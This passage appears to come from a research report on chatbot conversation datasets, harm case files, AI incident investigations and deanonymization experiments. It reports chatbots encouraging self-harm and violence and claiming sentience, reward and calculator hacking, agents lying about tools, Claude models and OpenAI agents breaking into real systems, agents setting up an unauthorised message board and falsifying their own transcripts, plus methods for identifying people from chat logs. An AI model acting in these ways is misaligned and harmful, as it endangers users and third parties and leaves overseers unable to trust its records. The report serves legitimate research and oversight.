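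Shared links preserve some details that other collections lack. ShareChat includes the reasoning that Grok and Claude displayed to users, as well as the sources that Grok and Perplexity cited. However, under 1% of the conversations are with Claude, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) had to leave these out of an analysis because their records had a different format.

### Withdrawing a conversation

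The table compares the main collections. "None mentioned" means that the published account of consent or ethics does not describe a way to withdraw.

| Collection | Conversations | Period | What people agreed to | Main metadata | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 1.04 million; 4.7 million in the later release | April 2023 to May 2024; later release to July 2025 | Publication, confirmed in a second window | Date, model, region, browser, scrambled address | None mentioned |
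| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1 million | April to August 2023 | Release, under the terms of use | Model, language, safety scores | None mentioned |
| LMArena | 140,000 | April to July 2025 | Terms of use | Both models, vote, session | Licence is irrevocable under the September 2025 terms |
| ShareLM add-on | Few users | Continuous | Public release after 24 hours | Time, web address, random user ID | On request, but older copies survive |
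| Measure Protocol panel | About 395,000, divided by topic | July to October 2025 | Paid research use | Time | None mentioned |
| InVivoGPT | 138,231 | December 2022 to January 2026 | Paid research use, with the risks explained | Time, model, type of content | None mentioned, but the team will delete the data |
| Shared links | 142,808 in ShareChat; 244,484 in *sharetrawl* | ShareChat to October 2025; *sharetrawl* updated weekly | Sharing by link | Varies by platform | *sharetrawl* requires researchers to delete removed conversations |

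Contributors cannot fully withdraw their conversations from a dataset once it is public. ShareLM's terms warn users that someone has very likely downloaded and saved an old version. *sharetrawl* asks researchers to delete any conversation that its maintainers have removed, but it relies on the researchers to comply.

Withdrawal can also conflict with privacy. ShareLM asks for a user's random ID before it removes their conversations, since otherwise anyone could have another person's data deleted. *EduWild* stores no user identifiers, which is safer for users but would make it hard for the team to find one person's conversations if that person later wanted to withdraw them.

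Karnam and colleagues, by contrast, keep InVivoGPT on secure servers, do not share it with third parties, and will delete it within three years of completing the project. This protects donors well, but other researchers cannot recheck the findings, and anyone who learns of a new kind of fault in 2030 will not be able to look for it in the data.

Donors of any kind may also reveal more than they intended. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that some WildChat users included sensitive personal information even though they had agreed to publication.

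### How much the collections differ

Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, tested how much seven collections differ. They hid the models' replies, deleted obvious clues such as the tags that replace names, and trained software to identify which collection a conversation came from. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. It could tell even the two releases of WildChat apart 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

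Differences in topic explain only a little of this. When Suh and Chang matched conversations from three pairs of collections by subject, purpose, length and other features, the software's accuracy fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points, to between 75% and 83%. They did not test whether models fail at different rates in each collection, and some of the differences may be trivial habits of wording. But a researcher who finds a fault in 1% of WildChat conversations has little reason to assume the same rate in LMSYS-Chat-1M, let alone in ChatGPT. The only way to find out is to compare a public collection with private logs, which outsiders cannot do.

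### OpenAI's test of WildChat

Sheahan and Carroll made this comparison at OpenAI by running deployment simulations on a random sample of about 100,000 WildChat conversations. Five newer models wrote the replies: o3 and the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A grading model checked for 19 kinds of misbehaviour, of which 11 involved forbidden content and 8 were other faults, such as lying about tools. The researchers then compared the results with rates from roughly 200,000 or more real conversations per model.

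They found that 95% of the predictions were within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the true rate, or a factor of about 11. If the prediction was 10 cases per 100,000, for example, the true rate would usually be between about 1 and 110. Errors were 1.86 times as large as when OpenAI used its own recent traffic. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.65, compared with 0.91 in OpenAI's main study, which covered fewer models.

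An error of up to elevenfold is acceptable for telling a common fault from a very rare one, but far too large for deciding whether a new model is safer than the last, because rates often change by a factor of two or three between releases. The correlation also has the weakness described earlier, that some faults are always more common than others. In a separate test that partly addresses this, Sheahan and Carroll ranked the five models on each fault, first by WildChat rate and then by real rate. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57, where chance would give about zero. WildChat therefore gives some indication of which model is worse, but not enough to settle a close comparison.

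The test was somewhat easier than an outsider's task would be. OpenAI ran the replies through the safety systems it uses in ChatGPT, while outsiders usually have only the API and cannot see the hidden reasoning.

Sheahan and Carroll's second experiment was closer to what an outsider could do. They sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies through their APIs, and asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether anything in each reply was misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes conversations. The two tests ranked those 11 models almost identically, agreeing on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs.

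This is surprising, since WildChat is full of ordinary requests and 3% of the sampled conversations consisted of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll suggest two explanations but do not know which is right. Ordinary conversations may reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as inventing facts. They also warn that an OpenAI grader may favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the grader barely changed the ranking, but o3 is an OpenAI model too, so this does little to rule out favouritism.

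### How old conversations reveal new faults

WildChat's original replies come mainly from GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. Researchers can study these replies too, as *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) does with 100,000 conversations. But replies from these models cannot contain a fault that first appeared in a later one, such as GPT-5.1.

The users' questions go out of date more slowly. People asked chatbots to do arithmetic in 2023 and still do. OpenAI replayed GPT-5 conversations and found that old questions can trigger a new model's fault. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking when it answered WildChat's much older questions, at a rate similar to that in real use.

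Researchers need to keep all the earlier messages in a conversation to interpret the final one. Tannenbaum (2026), in *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, examined 670 commercial conversations and 7,463 from a public research collection. In 50% of the commercial conversations and 45% of the public ones, the final message left out something the user had mentioned earlier, such as a budget or a comparison. A model given only "Which one is better?" would lack the context needed to answer the question the user meant.

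Even the full opening has a drawback, because it includes an older model's replies. GPT-5.4 may have to continue a conversation after GPT-3.5 made a mistake that GPT-5.4 would have avoided. LMArena's results for Gemini suggest that another model's earlier reply can make a difference. The problem is limited in WildChat, where about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had only one or two user messages. But short conversations are also of little use for studying faults that develop slowly.

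### Why the method fails for agents

Sheahan and Carroll marked six of the 19 categories as most relevant to agents, including lying about tools, misrepresenting whether work is complete and promising to continue a task in the background. Prediction errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the other 13.

Sheahan and Carroll's 37-fold error for the six categories cannot be the same kind of average as the 3.6-fold error they report across all 19. Even if the other 13 predictions had been perfect, the six would have raised a simple average above 12-fold. Most likely, a few very large errors dominate the 37-fold figure. Calculator hacking is one of the six, and it was predicted well from WildChat for GPT-5.1. The method can therefore predict a fault that involves a tool, but researchers cannot rely on it to do so.

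The failures occur because WildChat doesn't capture how people use agents today. A WildChat user who wanted help with a program pasted in code and received text in return. An agent today might work directly in the user's files and run the program, but a conversation from 2023 contains neither the files nor the results. WildChat also lacks the requests that people make once they know a model can work alone for hours.

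The real rates in this test came from ChatGPT, which handles far fewer agent tasks than Codex, so WildChat would presumably predict faults in Codex even less accurately. Sheahan and Carroll call for public collections of long sessions with tools, which companies could check against their private data without releasing it. None of the large collections in the table was built for that purpose, and an agent session may be harder to donate than a chat, because it can contain an employer's code or other people's documents.

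### What donated histories add

A donated history can show what happens between one person and a model over several years. InVivoGPT's donors had an average of 461 conversations each, spread over 714 days. Karnam and colleagues found that nearly 95% of users in WildChat-4.8M had only one conversation. Only 837 had at least 100 conversations over 90 days, the minimum for joining InVivoGPT.

WildChat can support some research on repeated use. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) followed 7,955 of its users and found that people quickly settled into fixed ways of phrasing requests. But the median user in that group had only eight sessions, and WildChat recorded only what people did on one free website.

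InVivoGPT comes from ordinary ChatGPT accounts, and the donors wrote most of their messages before they knew of the study. This allowed Karnam and colleagues to study how ChatGPT influences the direction of a conversation. The share of conversations in which users followed at least one of its suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50% over the period, rising markedly after GPT-4o's release. No single conversation would show this change. ChatGPT may have become more persistent or users more trusting, and either would matter to researchers studying dependence on AI. GPT-4o also labelled the conversations, so the exact percentages depend on how it classified them.

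Donated histories are also more recent than WildChat. InVivoGPT runs to January 2026, so it can include replies from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 as people received them.

The main weakness of donated collections is that they depend on who donates and what they choose to share. The Center for Humane Technology calls donated transcripts an imperfect workaround for lack of access to the data that companies hold. People who will sell their chat history for a few dollars may differ from those who refuse, especially in what they discuss. InVivoGPT's minimum of 100 conversations also excludes occasional users, who may be more easily misled by a confident mistake. Donors can delete chats before they request their data, and the export doesn't show what is missing.

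### How many rare cases to expect

If a behaviour occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations, the expected number of cases in InVivoGPT is

138,231 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 1.4.

The chance of finding at least one case is about 75% if the conversations are independent. WildChat's first release would contain about 10 cases and WildChat-4.8M about 47, but all of them would be faults in the older models that produced the replies.

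Even an expected count of 1.4 cases is optimistic for most purposes, because a fault is usually specific to a particular model, and InVivoGPT covers more than three years and many versions of ChatGPT. If one version produced a tenth of the conversations, the expected number of cases for that version would be 0.14, and the chance of seeing any would be about 13%.

The conversations are not independent either, since they come from only 300 people. Suppose a fault affects 1 in 1,000 users, perhaps those with a particular delusion, and appears in 1% of their conversations. The overall rate is still 1 in 100,000 and the expected number of cases still 1.4, but the chance that at least one of the 300 donors is such a user is only about 26%. Most studies of this size would find no cases, while a few would find four or five from one person, which might make the fault look common.

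For a fault of this kind, the number of donors matters more than the number of conversations. A study would need about 3,000 donors for a 95% chance of including at least one affected user. At InVivoGPT's rate of $7 for a survey and a conversation history, paying them would cost about $21,000, plus recruitment and secure storage. Recruiting the people most likely to be affected would probably be a bigger obstacle than money, since someone in a crisis is unlikely to sign up for a paid study of their chats.

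## Case files from users and incidents

Some people share their logs with researchers after a harmful experience with a chatbot. These logs are case files, which researchers collect because they already know something unusual happened. Companies hold similar files on AI agents that have done serious damage. Starting from known cases saves researchers from searching hundreds of thousands of ordinary conversations for one example. But the number of cases depends on who comes forward and what a company notices, so researchers cannot use it to estimate how common the behaviour is.

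### Nineteen people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. In a delusional spiral, a user and a chatbot reinforce a false belief over many exchanges, for example that the user has discovered faster-than-light travel or that the chatbot is conscious. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, an average of about 20,600 messages per person.

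From September 2025 to January 2026, the Stanford-led team ran an online survey where people could describe their experience and upload their logs. Others shared logs through the Human Line Project, a non-profit support community for people emotionally harmed by AI. Journalists referred some participants after investigating their stories, and the reporting confirmed the real-life events described in the logs. On the research project's website, SPIRALS, people can still describe a harmful experience and choose whether to include transcripts.

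With its members' consent, the Human Line Project removed identifiers from their logs before the researchers saw them. The researchers de-identified all the logs before analysis and will not release them in full. They have published their coding scheme, their software and the codes assigned to the messages, along with short quotations and a summary of each person's case.

The quotations and summaries still carry some risk, because several participants had already appeared in prominent news stories and a reader might be able to match a quoted line to a named person. One summary describes a user who died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Family members supplied some of the logs, presumably including this user's, so at least one person in the study probably never agreed to take part.

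### What the coding found

The researchers reduced an initial 53 codes to 28, covering sycophancy, emotional attachment, delusional content, harm and mental health. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score how well each code fitted each message, with the three preceding messages as context. They then compared its results with their own on 560 messages.

Gemini agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, it scored 0.566, close to the 0.613 among the human raters themselves. Agreement was much lower for some codes, such as whether the chatbot had misrepresented its abilities, where Gemini scored only 0.08.

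| What the messages contained | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Delusional thinking by the user | 15.5% | User messages |
| The chatbot presenting itself as sentient | 21.2% | Chatbot messages |
| The chatbot ascribing grand significance to the user or the chat | 37.5% | Chatbot messages |
| Any form of sycophancy | Over 70% | Chatbot messages, averaged across participants |
| The chatbot discouraging self-harm or suggesting outside help | 56.4% | Responses to 69 user messages about suicide or self-harm |
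| The chatbot encouraging or facilitating self-harm | 9.9% | The same |
| The chatbot discouraging violence | 16.7% | Responses to 82 user messages about violence |
| The chatbot encouraging or facilitating violence | 33.3% | The same |

The preprint gives conflicting figures for some of these rates, including both 17% and 33.3% for encouraging violence. For those rates, the table uses the figures in the summary of the published version (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026).

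Two researchers read every message that Gemini had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 for suicide or self-harm, but only 82 of 133 for violence. Without this check, the count of violent messages would have been 62% too high. They did not read all the unflagged messages, so the true totals could be higher, especially if users used euphemisms for suicide.

Most of these percentages describe messages, not people. The 9.9% figure represents about seven occasions, which could all involve one or two users. A few very long histories could also account for much of the 15.5% figure. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, which is why every participant had delusional messages.

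The study also has no comparison group. Chatbots summarised what the user had just told them in 36.3% of their messages, but they may do this just as often in conversations about tax returns. Moore and colleagues do not claim that their codes can distinguish delusional conversations from ordinary ones.

### How a spiral develops

These logs are most useful for showing how a problem develops over time. One participant began by using a chatbot to write fiction and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a fictional character. Another asked for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite its safeguards. The chatbot wrote one, and the user pasted it into several conversations, revising it as they went. A researcher who drew just one of those conversations at random would see a strange opening prompt and could not tell that a chatbot had written it.

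After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long.

This does not show that romantic messages kept people talking. Someone already attached to a chatbot is more likely both to declare love and to continue the conversation. It is also hard to tell whether the user or the model started a spiral. The user may write the first delusional message in a log but have got the idea from a chatbot, in a conversation that the user deleted or never shared. For nine of the 19 participants, the researchers could not determine which model was involved.

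Interviews can add information about what happened outside the chat. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who believed they had been through such a spiral. Many had started with practical tasks and moved towards emotional support, role-play or intense collaboration. Some contacted outsiders or pursued patents for ideas they had developed with the chatbot. Participants also described lost sleep, lost money and strained relationships.

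These consequences might never appear in a log, but an interview relies on memory, and people may describe events differently once they no longer hold a belief. Logs and interviews are therefore most useful when they cover the same person. Moore and colleagues report that they interviewed many of their participants in related work and that the accounts matched the logs. But if the two studies share many participants, they do not provide independent evidence that the pattern is widespread.

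### Turning the transcripts into tests

Old case files can also be used to test newer models. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses 589 conversation histories from 18 participants, containing 12,591 messages and divided into overlapping windows of up to 20 messages. At each user message in a window, the tested model receives the original conversation up to that point and writes a reply. The next test discards that reply and returns to the original transcript.

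Every model tested showed less delusional, sycophantic, relationship-building and harm-facilitating behaviour than the original chatbots, but all still showed some of these behaviours. Larger or newer models were not consistently better.

The comparison with the original chatbots exaggerates the improvement. Most of the original conversations were with GPT-4o, but when the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same histories, it also behaved substantially better. One reason is that they had chosen conversations because they were harmful. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to a certain prompt 30% of the time, and researchers collect only those replies. Every reply in the collection is harmful, but rerunning the same model would produce harmful replies only about 30% of the time.

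The rerun also lacked the original system prompts and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, either of which could have made its behaviour worse in the original conversations. It is therefore more informative to compare a newer model's score with the GPT-4o rerun than with the original transcripts.

The tests also miss much of what makes a spiral unusual. They cover up to 20 messages at a time, while some users exchanged tens of thousands over several months. A better model might have changed the course of the conversation early on, but the tests always continue with what the original user wrote next. Context seems to matter, since GPT-5.4 showed more delusional behaviour and discouraged violence less often when given more of the conversation.

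### Collections of user complaints

A much larger collection, announced in 2026, contains over three thousand examples of reward hacking from everyday use, in which a model appears to complete a task without doing what was intended. The consequences range from minor inconveniences to losses of thousands of dollars. Many of the examples appear to be users' own reports. The announcement does not explain how the compilers collected the examples or whether they checked them against full logs.

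The three thousand examples are only leads until someone checks them. Several reports may describe the same event, and some users may blame the model for their own unclear instructions. Even if every report were accurate, the total would be a poor measure of how often models behave this way, because it depends on how many people use them and how many of those people complain. The collection probably contains few examples of faults that users rarely notice, such as calculator hacking.

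Public reports often lack the most useful evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that existing reporting systems rely largely on public information, which leaves out sensitive records such as an agent's reasoning or browser history. If an agent deletes a user's files, for example, the user may have a screenshot of the damage, but researchers need the company's logs to investigate why the agent did it.

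### Negotiating access to incident records

In 2026 Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The logs of these tests contain no private customer conversations, so they are easier to share than the logs of delusional spirals. They can still contain trade secrets or information that would help attackers.

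Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching 141,006 test runs. It found the fourth in August while collecting transcripts to share with the evaluator METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

On 9 September 2026, Anthropic announced that METR would investigate these incidents independently. The agreement lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information with it. It runs for eight weeks at first, and the two sides can agree to extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it considers necessary.

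If the eight weeks began with the announcement, they ended in early November. METR does not appear to have published any results yet. Its *Updates* page, whose newest entry is from 5 November, lists no report on the Claude incidents, but the page is incomplete, since it omits METR's August report on an incident at OpenAI.

The OpenAI report shows how such an arrangement can work. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers during another cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the six days its three researchers spent at OpenAI. The researchers worked from about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on a message board they had set up without permission.

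OpenAI could redact anything not already public and decided which dates METR could investigate. It limited the published report to thirty excerpts of raw reasoning, although METR's private report had more than a hundred. METR could describe the terms of its access, and it said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from redactions noted in the report. OpenAI also invited the researchers back twice and gave them a more complete set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps. The outside groups in Anthropic's pilot had no comparable way to follow up on a surprising result.

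METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that it depends on good relationships with AI companies and does not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in. These concerns affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, though METR stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

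The terms of METR's other work with Anthropic vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, report that Anthropic could have vetoed their review entirely but redacted nothing. For the heavily redacted assessment of AI research described earlier, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, which at least lets readers see how much they are taking on trust.

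Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and conclusions. This is a reasonable way to handle secrets, but it leaves later researchers little material to study. If an evaluator such as METR reaches a wrong conclusion about an incident, someone will need the original transcripts to find out why.

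### Why incident records are worth keeping

Anthropic has changed its mind about its own incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude's reasoning often referred to the internet as a simulation. By September, after studying the same transcripts more closely, it had concluded that Claude had been too ready to dismiss evidence that its targets were real. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

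Some of the new evidence came from rerunning the models. Anthropic restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and varied how clear it was that the systems were real. Clearer evidence did little to change the model's actions until it was unambiguous. In another incident, an internal research model had stopped its attack after identifying its target as real. It continued in most reruns, so the original transcript had made the model look safer than it was. Anthropic could find this out only because it had kept both the transcript and the model.

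Records can also be wrong. METR found that OpenAI's agents had worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained such falsified passages, though all the examples it saw were small. An archive of agent logs would therefore need other records to check them against, such as logs from the servers the agents contacted.

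An incident record is much more informative when it includes the runs in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%). The figure applies only to that test, in which Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off, but other researchers could try to reproduce it.

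According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations in depth. The aim would be to learn what drove the behaviour and how the model's training and the conditions of its use led to it.

### Combining cases with large samples

Researchers can use case files to decide what to look for in a larger sample. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts began with known incidents, and the same approach could work for delusional spirals. Researchers could use the 28 codes to write questions for an aggregate query, and a company could then count how often each behaviour occurs among its users. Anthropic's study of disempowerment did something similar, but it counted single conversations, so it would have missed a ritual message that a user carried from one chat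 to the next.

A large sample can also provide the missing comparison group. Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot's claims to be sentient are a warning sign. The probability that a user who sees such a claim comes to harm is

P(harm | claim) = P(claim | harm) × P(harm) / P(claim).

The case files give a rough value for the first term on the right, since the chatbot made such claims in 18 of the 19 logs (95%). This may be too high, because the researchers chose logs that showed signs of delusion. The other two terms have to come from elsewhere. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 users comes to this kind of harm and that 5% of all users see such a claim. The risk for those who see one is about 1 in 530, or 19 times the average. If 60% of all users see such claims, the risk is only about 1.6 times the average, and the claims are almost useless as a warning sign.

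The comparison should use people's whole histories, because someone with 20,000 messages has had far more chances to see a claim of sentience than someone with 20. InVivoGPT's long histories would suit this better than WildChat, but other researchers cannot use them.

Moore and colleagues recommend that AI companies give independent researchers and public health authorities anonymised data on harmful events through secure repositories. They want the data to include borderline cases, where the pattern of use looked worrying but the user came to no harm. Comparing these with the 19 harmful cases could help show which warning signs matter, and perhaps what stopped some of the spirals.

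## Experiments in identifying people from de-identified conversations

In August 2006, AOL's research division published about 20 million web searches by more than 650,000 people for researchers to study. It had replaced account names with numbers, but the searches contained personal details, and New York Times reporters soon traced one number to a woman in Georgia. AOL took the file down within days, but other people had already copied it, and copies are still online.

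People write much more to a chatbot than to a search engine, and a language model with web search can now do much of the work of identifying them from what they wrote. Several research groups tested this in 2026 using the full text of conversations, whereas the Imperial College auditors had only summaries of Claude conversations.

### The Anthropic interviews

On 4 December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that Claude had conducted with people, including 125 scientists, about their use of AI at work. Anthropic had removed some identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) tried to match the scientists' descriptions of their research to published work. A model found 24 interviews that mentioned a publication. A second model searched the web for each publication and rated its confidence in the match. Li checked the seven most confident matches by hand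 and accepted six.

Finding a paper does not always identify the interviewee, because a paper can have several authors. But some of the six matches were theses, which have only one author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents, so an attacker could try all 1,250 interviews for less than $625.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) used a different system on 33 of the scientists. It named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct. For the other 22, the model refused or gave no name. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) later searched all 1,250 interviews and reported 43 matches (3.4%). Nearly all of these matches required the same person to appear in at least three of four separate searches.

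None of these counts is certain, because the researchers had no list of participants to check them against. Close agreement between a transcript and a public record makes coincidence unlikely but not impossible. Repeating the search removes some random errors, though a model could make the same mistake four times. The true number of identifiable people could also be higher, since each search may have missed some.

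The day after the release, Li wrote to Anthropic and proposed that it take the interviews down, at least temporarily, and ask participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the public release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to remain anonymous. It called the redactions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". A company spokesperson adds in Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* that Anthropic did not attribute any response to an individual and follows strict de-identification rules in research where people expect anonymity.

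This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic published the interviews without permission, but it does less to show that participants accepted the risk of strangers identifying them. The script for interviews with the general workforce told participants that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Anthropic kept to the wording of that promise, but a participant could reasonably have taken it to mean that readers would not learn who they were. Li does not quote a similar assurance from the scientists' interviews, and Anthropic has not published the full consent process, so it is unclear what the six scientists understood.

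The advice to leave out identifying details was also hard to follow. The interviewer asked scientists to describe a recent project from the first idea to the final result, then asked for more detail. A scientist who answered fully would supply the details that were used to find the resulting paper. Some participants also criticised their colleagues, who had not consented.

### Matching accounts across websites

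To measure accuracy properly, researchers need people whose identities they already know. Lermen and colleagues found 987 people who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles from their accounts on Hacker News, a technology discussion site. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts, then tried to match each LinkedIn profile to the right account among about 89,000.

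Their system summarised what each person had written, found the accounts with the most similar summaries, and used stronger models to compare the best candidates. It gave each match a confidence score, so an attacker could act only on the matches with the highest scores. Precision is the share of proposed matches that are correct, and recall is the share of all the people that the system matches correctly. Recall was 45.1% at 99% precision and 54.2% at 90% precision. An older method, developed to identify Netflix users from their film ratings, had a recall of only 0.1% at both precision levels.

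At 90% precision, recall fell gradually as the number of candidate accounts grew, from 68% with 1,000 accounts to 55% with 89,000. By extending this trend, the researchers estimate a recall of about 45% with a million candidates and 27% with 100 million. The last figure is very uncertain because it assumes the trend continues for a pool over a thousand times larger than any they tested. They also acknowledge that people who link their accounts publicly may reveal more than people who are trying to stay anonymous.

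In that test every person had a matching account, whereas many people in a real archive would have no public profile to find. Let π be the share of people who have a match. Suppose the attacker names the right account for a share *T* of them and a wrong account for a share *W*, and also names an account for a share *F* of the people who have no match. Then

precision = π*T* / [π*T* + π*W* + (1 − π)*F*].

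For example, suppose *T* is 50% and both *W* and *F* are 1%. If everyone has a match, 98% of the attacker's names are correct. If only 1 person in 100 has one, the figure falls to about 33%.

Lermen and colleagues separately tested their method on Reddit users. They report that it would still find about 9% of the people with a match, at 90% precision, even if only 1 person in 10,000 had one. This would require *F* to be no higher than about one in a million, and they tested about 5,000 people without a match, far too few to measure such a low rate. Even if the system named none of them, *F* could be as high as 0.06%, and then only about 1.5% of the attacker's names would be correct. The attack is effective when a match is likely to exist, but its accuracy is still unknown for a collection of mostly untraceable people.

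### What automatic redaction leaves behind

WildChat's maintainers used software to remove personal details before releasing the dataset. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) ran a different detector on a sample of the released conversations, and it flagged some kind of personal detail in over 70% of users' queries.

That figure overstates the danger, because the detector also flagged organisations and possibly fictional characters, and sometimes mistook computer code for web addresses. But it also found real people's contact details and a real passport number. Almost 15% of queries mentioned a sensitive subject outside the detector's categories, such as sexual preferences or drug use. For example, one user asked how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk. This question contains no name or number to remove, but it could embarrass the user if someone identified them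 from the rest of the conversation.

Wen and Li tested whether removing names prevents identification. They generated 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had discussed their work publicly on Reddit, so they knew whom each interview was based on. The five best systems each identified 47% to 48% of the people. Wen and Li then masked names in 143 interviews where at least one system had succeeded. After masking, at least one system still identified the person in 85.3% of them.

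The masking changed only 0.42% of the text. A description of someone's job, project and dates can identify them even without names. Replacing such details with plausible false ones worked better, reducing the systems' average accuracy from 75.1% to 34.2%, compared with 62.0% for masking. However, false details would make many logs useless for research. A researcher checking whether a model had invented a fact could no longer distinguish the model's errors from false details added to the archive.

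The risk also depends on how much public information exists about the person. On average, the systems confidently and correctly identified 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors, perhaps because a professor's papers and employer are easy to find together. Many chatbot users have a smaller public record than either group. Blocking web search would not protect everyone, because three open models identified 15% to 28% of the people from what they had learned in training.

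### Tests on real chat logs

Chatbot users often ask about things other than themselves, unlike interviewees, who are asked to describe themselves. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined 1,916 ChatGPT sessions from their own group, which had at most 12 possible users. They selected 30 conversations relevant to privacy and masked the names, email addresses and file paths in them. They then gave the conversations together to a model with web search.

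The model combined a rough location, an affiliation, a research topic and the timing of events to name one person, and the researchers confirmed that this person belonged to the group. Most of the other conversations only narrowed the search to a broad set of people. This experiment shows that a model can identify someone from masked chat logs, but it is too small to show how often this happens.

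In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) studied whether software could link an anonymous conversation to earlier ones by the same user. The software correctly linked at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of about 30 people who used coding agents, and for up to 10% of WildChat users. At the same setting, it made a false link for 10% of people who had no earlier conversations in the data.

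The WildChat results are a poor basis for identifying anyone. If half the users had earlier conversations and half did not, at least half of the people the software linked would be false matches. The results for coding agents are more worrying, perhaps because people keep returning to the same project. Rewriting the text to hide personal details or writing style made little difference.

If an attacker links two conversations by the same user, and the user gives their name in one, the attacker can attach that name to the other. Linking alone does not reveal the name. Deleting user identifiers from an archive does not fully prevent an attacker from linking conversations.

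### Inferring traits without a name

An attacker may also infer a trait, such as a user's age or religion, without identifying the user. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) studied the donated ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users explicitly described their own demographics, then asked an open model to infer each person's country, gender and age group. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and penalise both wrong guesses and missed cases.

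| Trait | Always guessing the most common answer | Simpler software | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age group | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The model was much better than the simpler software at inferring country, but barely better at inferring age. Its country score may be higher than it would be on carefully de-identified text. Portuguese text strongly suggests Brazil in this group, and the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the researchers removed place names before the test.

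The model also made systematic mistakes. It correctly guessed the gender of only half of the women, often because it associated technical subjects with men. It placed many Nigerian and Pakistani users in the United States or Britain, and put none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age group. A company that used such guesses to decide which job advertisements to show people could harm those it misclassified as well as those it classified correctly.

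Knowing that someone is a woman in Brazil leaves over 100 million candidates, so it reveals much less than a name. But traits can help an attacker narrow a search. Inferring traits can also cause harm directly when someone who already knows whose log it is, such as an employer, uses it to guess the person's religion or politics.

### Long histories and unusual events

Some traits become apparent quickly. When the model settled on the correct country or gender, it typically did so within the first 5% of a person's messages. Naming someone usually takes more information, because the attacker has to combine clues until few people fit them all. If *N* people could have written the log, and shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on of them fit each clue, the expected number who fit every clue is

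*N* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ,

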